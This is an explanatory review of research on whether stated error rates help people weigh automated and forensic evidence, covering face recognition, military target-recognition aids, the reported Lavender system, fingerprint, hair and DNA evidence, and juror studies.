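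The ratio also has to come from photos like those in the case. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested eight face recognition programs on 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups. The groups hardly differed on passport photos. On simulated surveillance stills and video, a single calibration for everyone overstated the evidence for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and understated it for European ones. The gap between the most overstated and most understated groups was about fivefold.

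Suppose the single calibration is right for the average group and gives a likelihood ratio of 100. On Geradts's figures, the ratio should be about 47 for an Indonesian face and about 257 for a Northern European one. If the odds of a correct match were 1 to 100 beforehand, the match would have a 32% chance of being right for the Indonesian face and a 72% chance for the Northern European one, but the officer would see a ratio of 100 for both.

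Geradts found the same general pattern in two collections of real photos, but the gap between groups ranged from less than twofold to about fifteenfold, depending on the photos and the program. A laboratory therefore can't use a correction based on someone else's test.

Geradts also compared pairs of artificial people who closely resembled each other. Between 74% and 84% of these pairs received a likelihood ratio above 1, which counts as evidence that they were the same person, and 7% to 9% received one above 100. This is a problem because a database search picks out lookalikes, but a calibration based on random pairs of strangers includes few of them.

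Scores also fall as photos get worse. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using clear mugshots and then searched with degraded copies. When the person was in the database, the share of searches that passed the threshold dropped below 2% as quality fell. A reviewer who had learned what scores to expect from clear photos would have dismissed nearly every correct match.

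They propose ignoring the scores and running the search through ten separately trained versions of an algorithm. If the person is in the database, all ten versions should rank the same face first. If the person isn't, the versions are likely to rank different lookalikes first. The table shows how often all ten agreed in a search of 12,926 people with one photo each.

| Search photo | All ten agree, person present | All ten agree, person absent | Likelihood ratio |
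|---|---|---|---|
| Original mugshot | 99.9% | 5.7% | 18 |
| Low resolution | 78.1% | 3.6% | 22 |
| Very low resolution | 27.7% | 1.9% | 15 |

Poor photos make agreement much rarer, but when it occurs, it is about equally strong evidence at all three levels of quality. Agreement is therefore easier to interpret than a score, whose meaning changes with the photo. The test involved no human reviewers and covered only Black men's mugshots, which the researchers had degraded artificially. All ten versions had the same training photos.

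If the person sought is in the database in one search in ten, even a face that all ten versions agree on is right only about 60% to 71% of the time. Knowing this would tell a reviewer how much to trust such matches as a group, but the reviewer would need other evidence to pick out the wrong ones.

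## Do people using military target-recognition aids respond to stated error rates?

Some military researchers have given people the same target-recognition aid and told only some of them how often it errs. People who know the error rate adjust how readily they act on the aid's output, and may trust the aid more. There is little evidence that knowing the error rate alone helps them tell the aid's correct answers from its mistakes.

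### An aid that can recognise only friends

Soldiers sometimes shoot their own side because they can't tell who a distant figure is. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian research on an aid meant to prevent this. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query to the target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet decodes it and replies. A reply identifies the target as a friend, but without one the aid can report only "unknown", because the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken.

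As with a face match, the chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy depends on what share of the people a soldier meets are enemies. If 75% of friends have working transponders, 80% of unknown targets are enemies when the soldier meets equal numbers of enemies and friends, but only 31% are when one person in ten is an enemy.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated target-recognition aid, varied its reliability, and told half of them how reliable it was.

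They measured reliance through the criterion, which here means reluctance to shoot. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for any share of enemies and any set of costs, so the researchers could compare what people did with what they should have done. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion for an unknown target is

c = ln[(1 − r) / r] / d′,

where r is the share of unknown targets that are enemies and d′ is how well the person can tell enemies from friends by looking. For a person with a d′ of 1, the best criterion is about −0.7 if two-thirds of unknown targets are enemies and −1.4 if four-fifths are. Someone with a lower criterion than this is too ready to shoot at unknown targets, and so relies on the aid too much. Someone with a higher one relies on it too little.

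Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves. Those who were told the true figure adjusted their criterion more appropriately as the reliability changed, and Bryant concludes that disclosure led to appropriate trust and reliance. This is better evidence that a stated rate can improve behaviour than any of the face-matching experiments provide, though each group had only 12 people. Even with a stated rate, users can distinguish an enemy from a friend with a dead transponder only by looking more closely at the target.

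Participants trusted the aid more when they believed it was more reliable, and relied on it more when they trusted it more. Yet their beliefs about its reliability were not closely related to their reliance on it. Bryant infers that these beliefs affect behaviour only through trust. In a second experiment, changing how the aid switched on and displayed its answer altered people's trust but generally not their reliance.

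Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson studied how to display an aid's reliability and developed this work further in *Beyond Identity* (2011). One display used a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. According to Bryant, people with this display were better at telling enemies from friends. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability and identification were combined in one display than when they were shown separately. The experiment compared ways of showing reliability, so these gains do not measure the effect of disclosure itself.

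*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes an experiment in which twelve military police fired real M16 rifles fitted with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable, while wearing goggles that dimmed their vision to various degrees. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected the results. The experiment varied the aid's actual reliability, so it does not show what difference a warning about its errors would make.

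### Knowing about a delay

A handheld tracker that shows the positions of friendly soldiers is an alternative to the rifle-mounted aid. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested 24 people as they shot at figures in a simulated environment with each aid and with neither. Both aids helped them hit more enemy figures and shoot fewer friendly ones.

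In a second experiment with 24 people, the tracker sometimes showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier. Participants used it both with and without a warning about the delay. They shot significantly more friends than when the tracker was up to date, and the warning made no difference. They were strongly inclined to shoot with or without the warning, though they could have held their fire more often when they knew that the positions were out of date.

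The warning described what was wrong with the tracker, but not how often it would mislead them or where each friendly soldier was at that moment. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in ten seconds, and the tracker doesn't show in which direction. Wang's participants, by contrast, had a figure they could use to adjust how willing they were to shoot at any unknown target.

### Searching for mines with a known false alarm rate

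Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied an aid that searches sonar images for naval mines. Navies usually set such aids to give many false alarms, because a missed mine can do so much harm. Seventy adults from a Canadian university (average age 20) looked for artificial mines inserted into images of the seafloor. During some parts of the test, the aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

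The aid had two settings, each used for one block of 100 images, half of which contained a mine. It was right on 83 images in each block, but the mix of mistakes differed between settings.

| Setting | Mines marked, out of 50 | False alarms on 50 mine-free images | Marked images that contained a mine | Unmarked images that contained none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false alarm rate | 39 | 6 | 87% | 80% |
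| High false alarm rate | 45 | 12 | 79% | 88% |

All participants learned that the aid was imperfect and saw examples of its mistakes. Before each aided block, a randomly chosen group also heard the aid's false alarm rate and whether it was high or low.

The script for this group made false alarms sound twice as common as they were. It gave their frequency as 24% and 12% of "the trials", but those were the rates for images without a mine. The rates across all images were 12% and 6%. As printed, the script also seems to pair the higher false alarm rate with "fewer" detected mines, although the aid detected more mines at that setting. This may be an error in the article rather than in what participants heard.

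The informed group trusted the aid more than the uninformed group did (p = 0.04). Neither group's trust differed significantly between the two settings.

The uninformed group was more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms. Its average criterion was 1.01 at that setting and 1.12 at the low setting. The informed group's criterion hardly changed, at 1.09 and 1.12. Copying the aid would have shifted the criterion by about 0.5, so even the uninformed group followed the aid only loosely.

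Knocton and colleagues regard the steadier criterion as an improvement, because mines were equally common in both blocks. But the average criteria were all above 1, so participants were very reluctant to report a mine. The uninformed group's small shift towards reporting more mines may have been the better response for a ship's crew, who have much more to lose from a missed mine than from a false alarm.

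Knowing the aid's false alarm rate did not significantly improve people's ability to detect mines. The aid itself didn't help much either. After some practice, participants judged 84% of images correctly without it, 81% with it at the low setting, and 82% at the high setting. Their sensitivity was significantly worse at the high setting than without the aid. The aid was about as accurate as the participants, so they could have done better by following it when unsure and overruling it when confident.

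### Why a stated error rate can raise trust

People trusted the aid more after hearing how often it gave false alarms. One explanation is that the uninformed group had to judge the aid by the mistakes they noticed. False alarms are easier to notice than misses because the aid draws a rectangle around an ordinary rock, while a missed mine looks like any other patch of seafloor. People who judge an aid this way may underrate it.

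The informed group also had an explanation for the false alarms. According to the script, a commander had chosen the aid's setting, which affected how many mines it would find. A false alarm could then seem like a result of caution rather than a sign that the aid was broken. Knocton and colleagues suggest that this kind of information about how a system works may be what raised trust. A third possibility is that participants had expected an even higher rate.

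The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the informed group received the setting, the rate and the reason for it together. It also can't show that the extra trust was deserved. Participants found no more mines with the aid than they had without it, so the uninformed group's lower trust may have been more appropriate.

Knocton and colleagues recommend testing the effect of telling operators the positive predictive value, which here is the share of marked images that contain a mine. This value was 87% or 79% in their experiment, where half of the images contained a mine. It would be about 6% or 4% if one image in 100 contained a mine.

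### Confidence labels and explanations

An aid can also state how likely each piece of advice is to be right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 Australian undergraduates, who chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use, the risk of discovery and conditions such as rain. A computer adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

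The researchers told participants that the adviser was "only reasonably reliable" but didn't tell them it was right 75% of the time. Participants could still work out the rate from experience, because they learned after every mission whether the advice and their own choice had been correct. About half of them also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the advice was in fact right that often.

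| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without labels | 88% | 73% |
| Participants with labels | 89% | 72% |
| – when the label was "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| – when the label was "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

The labels made no overall difference, but participants paid attention to them. They accepted more of the advice labelled highly confident, whether it was right or wrong. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong was about the same with either label.

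Signal detection theory can also show whether they made good use of the labels. If all mistakes are equally bad, people with their average sensitivity should have a criterion of about −0.2 for advice that is right 60% of the time, and about −1.2 for advice that is right 90% of the time. Their averages were −0.23 and −0.53. They responded to the 60% advice almost exactly as they should have, but were too reluctant to follow the 90% advice.

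Perfect use of the labels would not have helped much either, because even the doubtful advice was right more than half the time. For someone with a d′ of 2, about the average here, perfect use would have raised overall accuracy only from 87.3% to 88.8%.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots who received automated advice about ice on their aircraft. Those pilots did benefit from seeing the system's confidence change. But when its confidence was low, its advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could improve by doing the opposite. Some did so every time, and so also rejected the advice when it was right.

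Showing the adviser's reasoning worked better than the labels. In half of the missions, graphs showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had factored in. If it had not factored in the rain, the graph had no rain symbol. With the graphs, participants accepted 91% of correct advice, compared with about 86% without them, and they decided about a second faster and trusted the adviser more.

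However, they rejected wrong advice about as often with the graphs (73%) as without them (72%), although the graphs contained the evidence of each mistake. The reasoning reduced total errors because they accepted more of the right advice, which raised their d′ from 1.81 to 2.15. They also became more inclined to agree in general.

Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told participants how reliable the advice would be before each block of missions. Participants rejected wrong advice less often when reliability was high, even when they could see the adviser's reasoning. When reliability was low, seeing the reasoning made them more likely to reject wrong advice and less likely to reject correct advice.

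### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested advice that contained no information. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial photos in each of 12 trials, for about two-thirds of a second per photo, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One photo then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which group it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

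The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decisions were theirs. They received no error rate and never learned whether an answer was right.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
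| Answers kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The robot's disagreement cut accuracy by 18 and 24 percentage points in the two experiments. It disagreed in half of the trials, so the loss across all trials was roughly half as large. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision on whether to fire about two-thirds of the time. They changed their minds less often when they had first seen civilians rather than enemies, and less often when their first answer was right.

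Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly disposed to trust unreliable AI, and argue that participants might have inferred from the random disagreements that the robot was faulty. But participants had little chance to do so in only 12 trials. If a person is right 70% of the time and an independent adviser is right 90% of the time, they will disagree in about four of 12 trials, compared with about six for a random adviser. Without feedback, few people could tell from that difference whether their adviser was accurate or random.

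Participants in the online experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who believes the robot is better has good reason to change an uncertain answer when it disagrees. The participants overestimated the robot, and the general warning did not correct this. If they had known that the robot was right only half the time, they would have had no reason to change any answer. Holbrook and colleagues gave no participants this figure, so the experiments show that a vague warning is weak but not whether an exact one would work.

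The task also did not resemble real target identification, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. It tested memory for symbols, and participants had only their own recollection to check. An analyst with surveillance footage or intercepted calls could consult those as well, if there was time.

### Lavender: a reported case from the war in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, reported what six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers had told it about an AI system called Lavender. According to the officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak had marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its widespread use to select people for bombing.

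One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women members, so any woman on the list had to be a mistake.

If this account is right, the reviewers knew the most important accuracy figure. The 90% came from checking people whom Lavender had already marked, so it was a positive predictive value, unlike most of the accuracy figures that police and test participants receive. It implies that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking whether a target was a woman would catch some of those mistakes, but it could not reveal that a man was a civilian, such as one who shared a militant's name or had a phone that once belonged to a militant.

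On this account, the army treated the error rate as a reason to approve the system rather than to discount its output. Acting on every name with a 90% chance of being right makes sense only if killing a wrongly marked person is less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one would rule this out, even without counting bystander deaths.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

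The officers and the military disagree about how the system worked and how carefully people reviewed its output. Records of how many names analysts rejected, and why, would help show how carefully people checked, but neither +972's report nor the military's response included them. The officers' account is evidence that people can know an error rate and still barely check the results, but it does not show how often this happened.

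## Do forensic examiners and jurors take error rates into account?

For a long time, forensic examiners told juries that their methods did not produce wrong matches, so jurors had no error rate to consider. Researchers have since measured some error rates and tested how mock jurors, people who read about a case and give a verdict, respond to them. Mock jurors often give a match less weight when they hear that examiners make mistakes, but they seldom reduce the weight by the amount the error rate would justify.

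### Claims of certainty

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged mark somebody left on an object, with a known person's print. The examiner looks at where the ridges end or split and reports an identification (one finger made both prints), an exclusion (different fingers made them) or an inconclusive result. According to a 2006 review by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examiners had to be 100% certain before reporting an identification.

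Some examiners told courts that their method had an error rate of zero or nearly zero when applied properly. They blamed wrong identifications on the examiner, not the method. Critics replied that nobody can separate the two, because the method depends on the examiner's judgment and no objective rule sets how much similarity is enough for a match. The distinction doesn't help jurors, who need to know how often a reported match is wrong, whoever is to blame.

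In 2002, the head of an FBI fingerprint unit testified that the bureau made a wrong identification about once every 11 years, a figure he had worked out from conversations with colleagues. The figure covers only the mistakes that somebody noticed. It also leaves out how many comparisons the bureau made, so a juror couldn't turn it into an error rate.

### The wrong man in Oregon

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A database search returned 20 candidates, and an FBI examiner identified one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, as the source. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed. The FBI later described the match to a court as a "100% identification".

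Agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings and no record that he had left the country. They told the court that he might have travelled under a false name, rather than taking the lack of evidence as a reason to doubt the match. Officials questioned by the inspector general's investigators could cite only the fingerprint as evidence for false travel documents at the time they first drafted that claim.

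On 13 April, Spain's police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness. On 19 May, an independent expert appointed by the court also matched the print to him. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. According to a later report by the Office of the Inspector General, Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI formally apologised to him and his family.

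The two men's prints were unusually alike. Ten of the features that examiners used to identify Mayfield also fitted Daoud. Daoud's prints were not in the database, which covered more than 47 million people, so the search found Mayfield's extremely similar print instead. A member of the board that certifies fingerprint examiners told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years, and all but one had come from computer searches.

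After the examiners saw ten similarities, they began to find more in blurred parts of the latent print, where Mayfield's print suggested what to look for. They also explained away differences. The upper left part of the latent print did not match Mayfield's print at all, so they decided another finger had made it, although the ridges ran smoothly across the gap.

The inspector general's office blamed the FBI's failure to revisit the match mainly on the similarity of the prints and on overconfidence in its examiners. It thought that agents' knowledge that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case probably contributed too. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the print had matched someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

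Believing that the error rate is zero makes this kind of mistake very hard to correct. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts out certain stays certain, however strong the contrary evidence, so the Spanish report could change the minds only of people who already thought the FBI might be wrong.

### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

After the Mayfield case, an FBI committee recommended testing examiners' accuracy. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, chosen to be difficult. The pairs from different people came from searches of the FBI's database, so they were close lookalikes, like the prints that had misled the examiners in the Mayfield case.

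The examiners made six wrong identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same person. Five examiners made all six wrong identifications, while 85% of examiners made at least one wrong exclusion.

No two examiners made the same wrong identification. Ulery and colleagues infer that a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six errors. That may be too optimistic for the most similar prints from different people, since four experienced examiners wrongly identified a print as Mayfield's. At least some of them, though, knew that a colleague had already reached a conclusion. The participants in Ulery's study knew they were being tested, and most had volunteered, so the error rate in everyday work could be different.

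A newer test, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), used the FBI's current, larger database. Its 156 examiners reported an identification for 62.6% of the pairs from one person and 0.2% of the pairs from different people, so an identification has a likelihood ratio of about 313. If the odds that two prints came from one person were even beforehand, an identification raises the probability to 99.7%, but if they were 1 to 1,000, it raises the probability to only 24%. Even odds of 1 to 1,000 may be too high for a man in Oregon with no other connection to a bombing in Spain.

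One participant made most of the wrong identifications in the newer test, so the average error rate is a poor guide to any particular examiner's accuracy. A juror would learn more from that examiner's own test results.

### What the President's advisers wanted jurors to hear

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) concluded that claims of certainty or of a "zero" error rate were scientifically indefensible. It accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but expected its false positive rate to be higher than many jurors assumed. The rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the FBI's study, or 1 in 18 based on a study by another crime laboratory. PCAST wanted examiners to report such figures in court.

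Those two figures are the upper ends of the statistical uncertainty. PCAST's best estimates were 1 in 604 and 1 in 24, and it acknowledged that problems with the studies might account for some of the gap between them. The study behind the higher figure reported a rate of 3.0%, and no wrong identifications among those that a second examiner had verified.

A juror who heard both upper figures would still have to choose between them. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that the defendant left the print at 1 to 10, and examiners always recognise a true match. An identification then raises the probability that the defendant left the print to about 97% if the false positive rate is 1 in 306, but to only 64% if the rate is 1 in 18.

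Error rates for other methods were higher or unknown. The one well-designed study of firearms examiners implied a false positive rate of 1 in 66, and bitemark studies typically found rates above 10%. Judicature's *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence* says that most forensic methods that US courts have admitted lack the test data needed to estimate their accuracy reliably.

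The Department of Justice later rejected several of PCAST's claims as fundamentally incorrect, including one about error rates. The argument continues in the courts. Criminal Legal News reports that New Jersey's Supreme Court has ordered a full hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence.

### Hair matches that sounded like proof

Before DNA testing of hair became routine, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope. The FBI and the Justice Department later reviewed old cases with two organisations of defence advocates. *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (Innocence Project, 2015) reports the interim results. In 268 trials, examiners had given testimony that helped to incriminate the defendant, and in 257 of those (96%) they had made erroneous statements. At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and states had already executed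 nine of them.

This 96% is the share of trials with flawed testimony, not the share of matches that were wrong. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) explains that some examiners stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, while others attached a statistical weight to the match.

The best figure for the matches themselves comes from a 2002 FBI study cited by PCAST. In 80 cases, the FBI laboratory had found hairs indistinguishable under the microscope, and DNA tests showed that in nine of them (11%) the hairs came from different people. The positive predictive value was therefore at most 89%. It could have been lower, because the tests used mitochondrial DNA, which relatives on the mother's side share, so hairs that matched on the DNA test could still have come from different people.

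A hair match that is correct at most 89% of the time can be useful alongside other evidence, but it doesn't justify claiming that the hair must be the defendant's. Jurors who heard that claim had no accuracy figure they could use to question it.

### What analysts believe about their own field

Better studies of error rates do not help if the people who testify don't know about them. Murrie, Gardner and Kelley (2019), in *Perceptions and estimates of error rates in forensic science*, surveyed 183 practising forensic analysts from various disciplines. Most could not say where their discipline's error rates were documented or published. Their estimates of those rates varied widely, and some were unrealistically low.

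The analysts thought that errors of every kind were rare and that false positives were the rarest. They generally preferred to avoid false positives, even if that meant more misses. In the fingerprint tests, examiners seem to act on that preference. In the 2025 test, their criterion for reporting an identification works out to about 1.3, which means they were very reluctant to report one, and they left more than a third of the pairs from the same person unidentified.

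Examiners allow for the possibility of error when they decide whether to report a match. But jurors can't infer from this caution how often reported matches are wrong, and an analyst who has never looked up the error rate can't tell them under cross-examination.

### Two ways for a DNA match to be wrong

Jurors already have beliefs about how reliable forensic evidence is. Martire, Ballantyne and colleagues (2019), in *Forensic science evidence*, found that lay people regard it as highly reliable and appear to underestimate false positives. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2019), in *Beliefs about error rates and human judgment in forensic science*, found more scepticism, with participants' average estimates of accuracy ranging from about 65% for document analysis to about 90% for DNA. Differences in how the two studies asked their questions may explain some of the disagreement.

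DNA evidence is a hard test of whether jurors can use an error rate, because the strength of a match usually depends far more on the laboratory's error rate than on how rare the DNA profile is.

Koehler, Chia and Lindsey (1995), in *The Random Match Probability in DNA Evidence*, tested whether mock jurors take laboratory error rates into account. Some participants heard only that the chance of a coincidental match was one in a billion. Others also heard that the laboratory made false positive errors in 2 of 100 cases. Another group heard a single figure of 2 in 100 that combined both risks.

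By the formula given earlier for combining coincidence and error, the likelihood ratio is about a billion for participants who heard only the coincidence figure, if they assume a perfect laboratory. For everyone else it is about 50, which is 20 million times smaller. People who heard the two numbers separately should therefore have convicted as often as people who heard the combined figure. They convicted more often than that group, and about as often as people who heard only the coincidence figure, so they hardly discounted the match for laboratory error.

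Jurors may still give DNA too little weight overall. In Schklar and Diamond's *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence* (1999), mock jurors considered a sexual assault case with similar figures and tended to give the DNA match less weight than Bayes' rule implied they should. This was partly because they brought in doubts of their own, such as the possibility that someone had tampered with the evidence. Allowing for those doubts narrowed the gap but did not close it.

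Jurors can both undervalue a match and ignore its error rate. Suppose the other evidence makes a defendant 20% likely to be the source. A DNA match from a laboratory with a 2% error rate should raise that to about 93%, and one from a perfect laboratory should raise it to near certainty. A juror who says "80%" in both cases has given the match too little weight and has not responded to the error rate.

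The doubts that Schklar and Diamond's participants brought with them may have been reasonable. Tampering is a real possibility, and neither of the stated figures covers it. A researcher who ignores it will conclude that jurors discount the evidence too much, when they are only allowing for more kinds of error than the researcher did.

### Admitting a mistake is possible

Fingerprint examiners have seldom given jurors numbers, so researchers have also tested whether the examiner's wording affects jurors' judgments. In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett and Mitchell (2013) ran two experiments in which lay people read about a criminal case with a fingerprint match. The examiner's description of the match varied from a plain statement to a detailed claim of near certainty, but the wording had little effect on how likely people thought it was that the suspect was guilty.

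People gave a fingerprint match less weight when the examiner admitted that a mistake was possible. The effect was the same whether the examiner was answering the prosecution or the defence. But the admission had less effect when the examiner also explained how fingerprint comparison works.

These mock jurors discounted the match, but there is no way to tell whether they discounted it by the right amount, because "possible" could mean one in ten or one in a million. The effect of the explanation is worrying, because a description of the method gives jurors no reason to think errors are rarer unless it mentions checks they hadn't assumed. The explanation may simply have made the examiner sound more competent.

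Proficiency tests, in which examiners judge prints whose source the testers know, give jurors more definite information. In *The Impact of Proficiency Testing Information and Error Aversions on the Weight Given to Fingerprint Evidence*, Mitchell and Garrett (2019) used a nationally representative sample of American adults as mock jurors and varied how well the examiner had done on such a test and which kind of error the examiner had made. The size of the error rate did matter here, since jurors gave less weight to the opinions of examiners who had done badly.

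The kind of error made no difference to the jurors, although it should have mattered a lot. Suppose two examiners each make ten mistakes on a test of 50 pairs from the same person and 50 from different people, but one makes only misses and the other only false positives. Both are 90% accurate, but a match reported by the second has a likelihood ratio of just 5, while the first reported no false matches on the test. Jurors who treat the two alike are discounting the first examiner's match too much or the second's too little.

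Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Evidence*, studied blind tests, in which examiners don't know that a case is a test. Two studies with about 1,400 American adults each used a trial transcript whose main evidence was a forensic examiner's match. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Juror Perceptions of Forensics*, describe this work as testing trust in both the expert and the evidence.

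Participants convicted less often when they heard that the examiner had done poorly on a test than when they heard nothing about the examiner's results. Hearing that the examiner had done well did not make them convict more often. Jurors who hear nothing about an examiner's record seem to assume that it is good, so the weakest examiners benefit most when their results are not disclosed. In the second study, cross-examination by a defence lawyer reduced guilty verdicts further when the examiner had done poorly. Jurors who hear about a bad test result may therefore still need help to see why it matters.

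### Why the same warning hurts fingerprints more than voices

The effect of an error rate depends partly on how reliable jurors already thought the method was. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 897 mock jurors written testimony about either a fingerprint match or a voice match. Most people are unfamiliar with voice comparison. Some of the testimony included error rates or likelihood ratios.

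The odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times as high with fingerprint evidence as with voice evidence. For example, if 25% of jurors would convict on the voice evidence, about 70% would convict on the fingerprint evidence. Hearing an error rate cut the odds of conviction on fingerprint evidence to about a third of what they were, which would lower that 70% to 43%. It had no such effect for voice evidence.

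Garrett and colleagues conclude that jurors adjust the weight they give evidence according to how reliable they already thought it was. Any error rate tells something to a person who thinks fingerprint examiners never err, but a person who already expects voice comparison to go wrong fairly often may learn nothing from the figure, or even find it reassuring. In the mine-hunting experiment described earlier, people who heard the aid's false alarm rate trusted it more.

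A simpler explanation may also be true, which is that few people convict on voice evidence to begin with, so the conviction rate has less room to fall. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment would have to make the rest of the case against the defendant stronger for voices than for fingerprints, so that conviction rates started out equal.

How much the fingerprint jurors should have discounted the match depends on the other evidence as well as the error rate. Suppose jurors learn that examiners err once in 306 comparisons, and will convict only if they are at least 95% sure that the defendant is the source. If the other evidence makes the defendant as likely as not to be the source, the match raises the probability to 99.7%, and learning the error rate should not change any verdict. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 100, the match raises the probability to only about 75%,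 and nobody should convict. A fall in convictions from 70% to 43% would be far too large in the first case and too small in the second.

### When the error rate belongs to an AI system

People have less settled views of AI systems than of fingerprints, and a court may need to judge both the system and the person who overruled it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan. Participants heard that the radiologist had worked without AI, that an AI system had also missed the problem, or that the system had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

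Some participants also heard how often the system was wrong. If it had missed the problem, they heard that 1% of the scans it passed as clear did have a problem. If it had found the problem, they heard that half of the scans it flagged had nothing wrong with them (a positive predictive value of 50%).

| What participants heard | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
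|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the stated rate eliminated the extra blame the radiologist received for disagreeing with the system. In the cancer case, the drop was less than six points, which could easily be chance with only about 130 people in each group. The 1% figure also helped the radiologist, again more clearly in the brain bleed case. It presumably made passing the scan look more reasonable, because an apparently reliable system had reached the same conclusion.

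These participants had a different task from a juror weighing fingerprint evidence. They already knew that the patient had been ill and that the system had correctly flagged the scan, so the error rate was relevant only to how seriously a careful radiologist should have taken the flag at the time.

It is hard to say whether the jurors discounted the brain bleed flag by the right amount. The system's flags were wrong half the time, so a flag meant an even chance that the patient was bleeding into the brain. Few doctors would want to dismiss that after a glance. But the radiologist had looked at the scan. If radiologists catch 90% of such bleeds and correctly clear 95% of healthy scans, a clear reading after a flag lowers the chance of a bleed from 50% to about 10%. A juror would need to know how carefully this radiologist had looked, and whether a 10% risk called for another test.

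When police find a defendant through face recognition, the jury may never hear about the search, let alone its error rate. Jurors are more likely to hear from a witness who picked the defendant from a photo lineup. If they don't know that software selected the defendant for resembling the culprit, they have no reason to give the witness's identification less weight.

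## Why do people discount too little in some settings and too much in others?

People who review AI advice often accept wrong outputs and overrule right ones in the same session. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications with the help of a system that got seven of them right. Participants averaged 52%, but would have scored 70% by always following the system. About half of their mistakes came from following wrong advice and half from rejecting right advice. That is roughly 2.4 mistakes of each kind per person, so on average they followed four in five of the wrong recommendations and rejected a third of the right ones.

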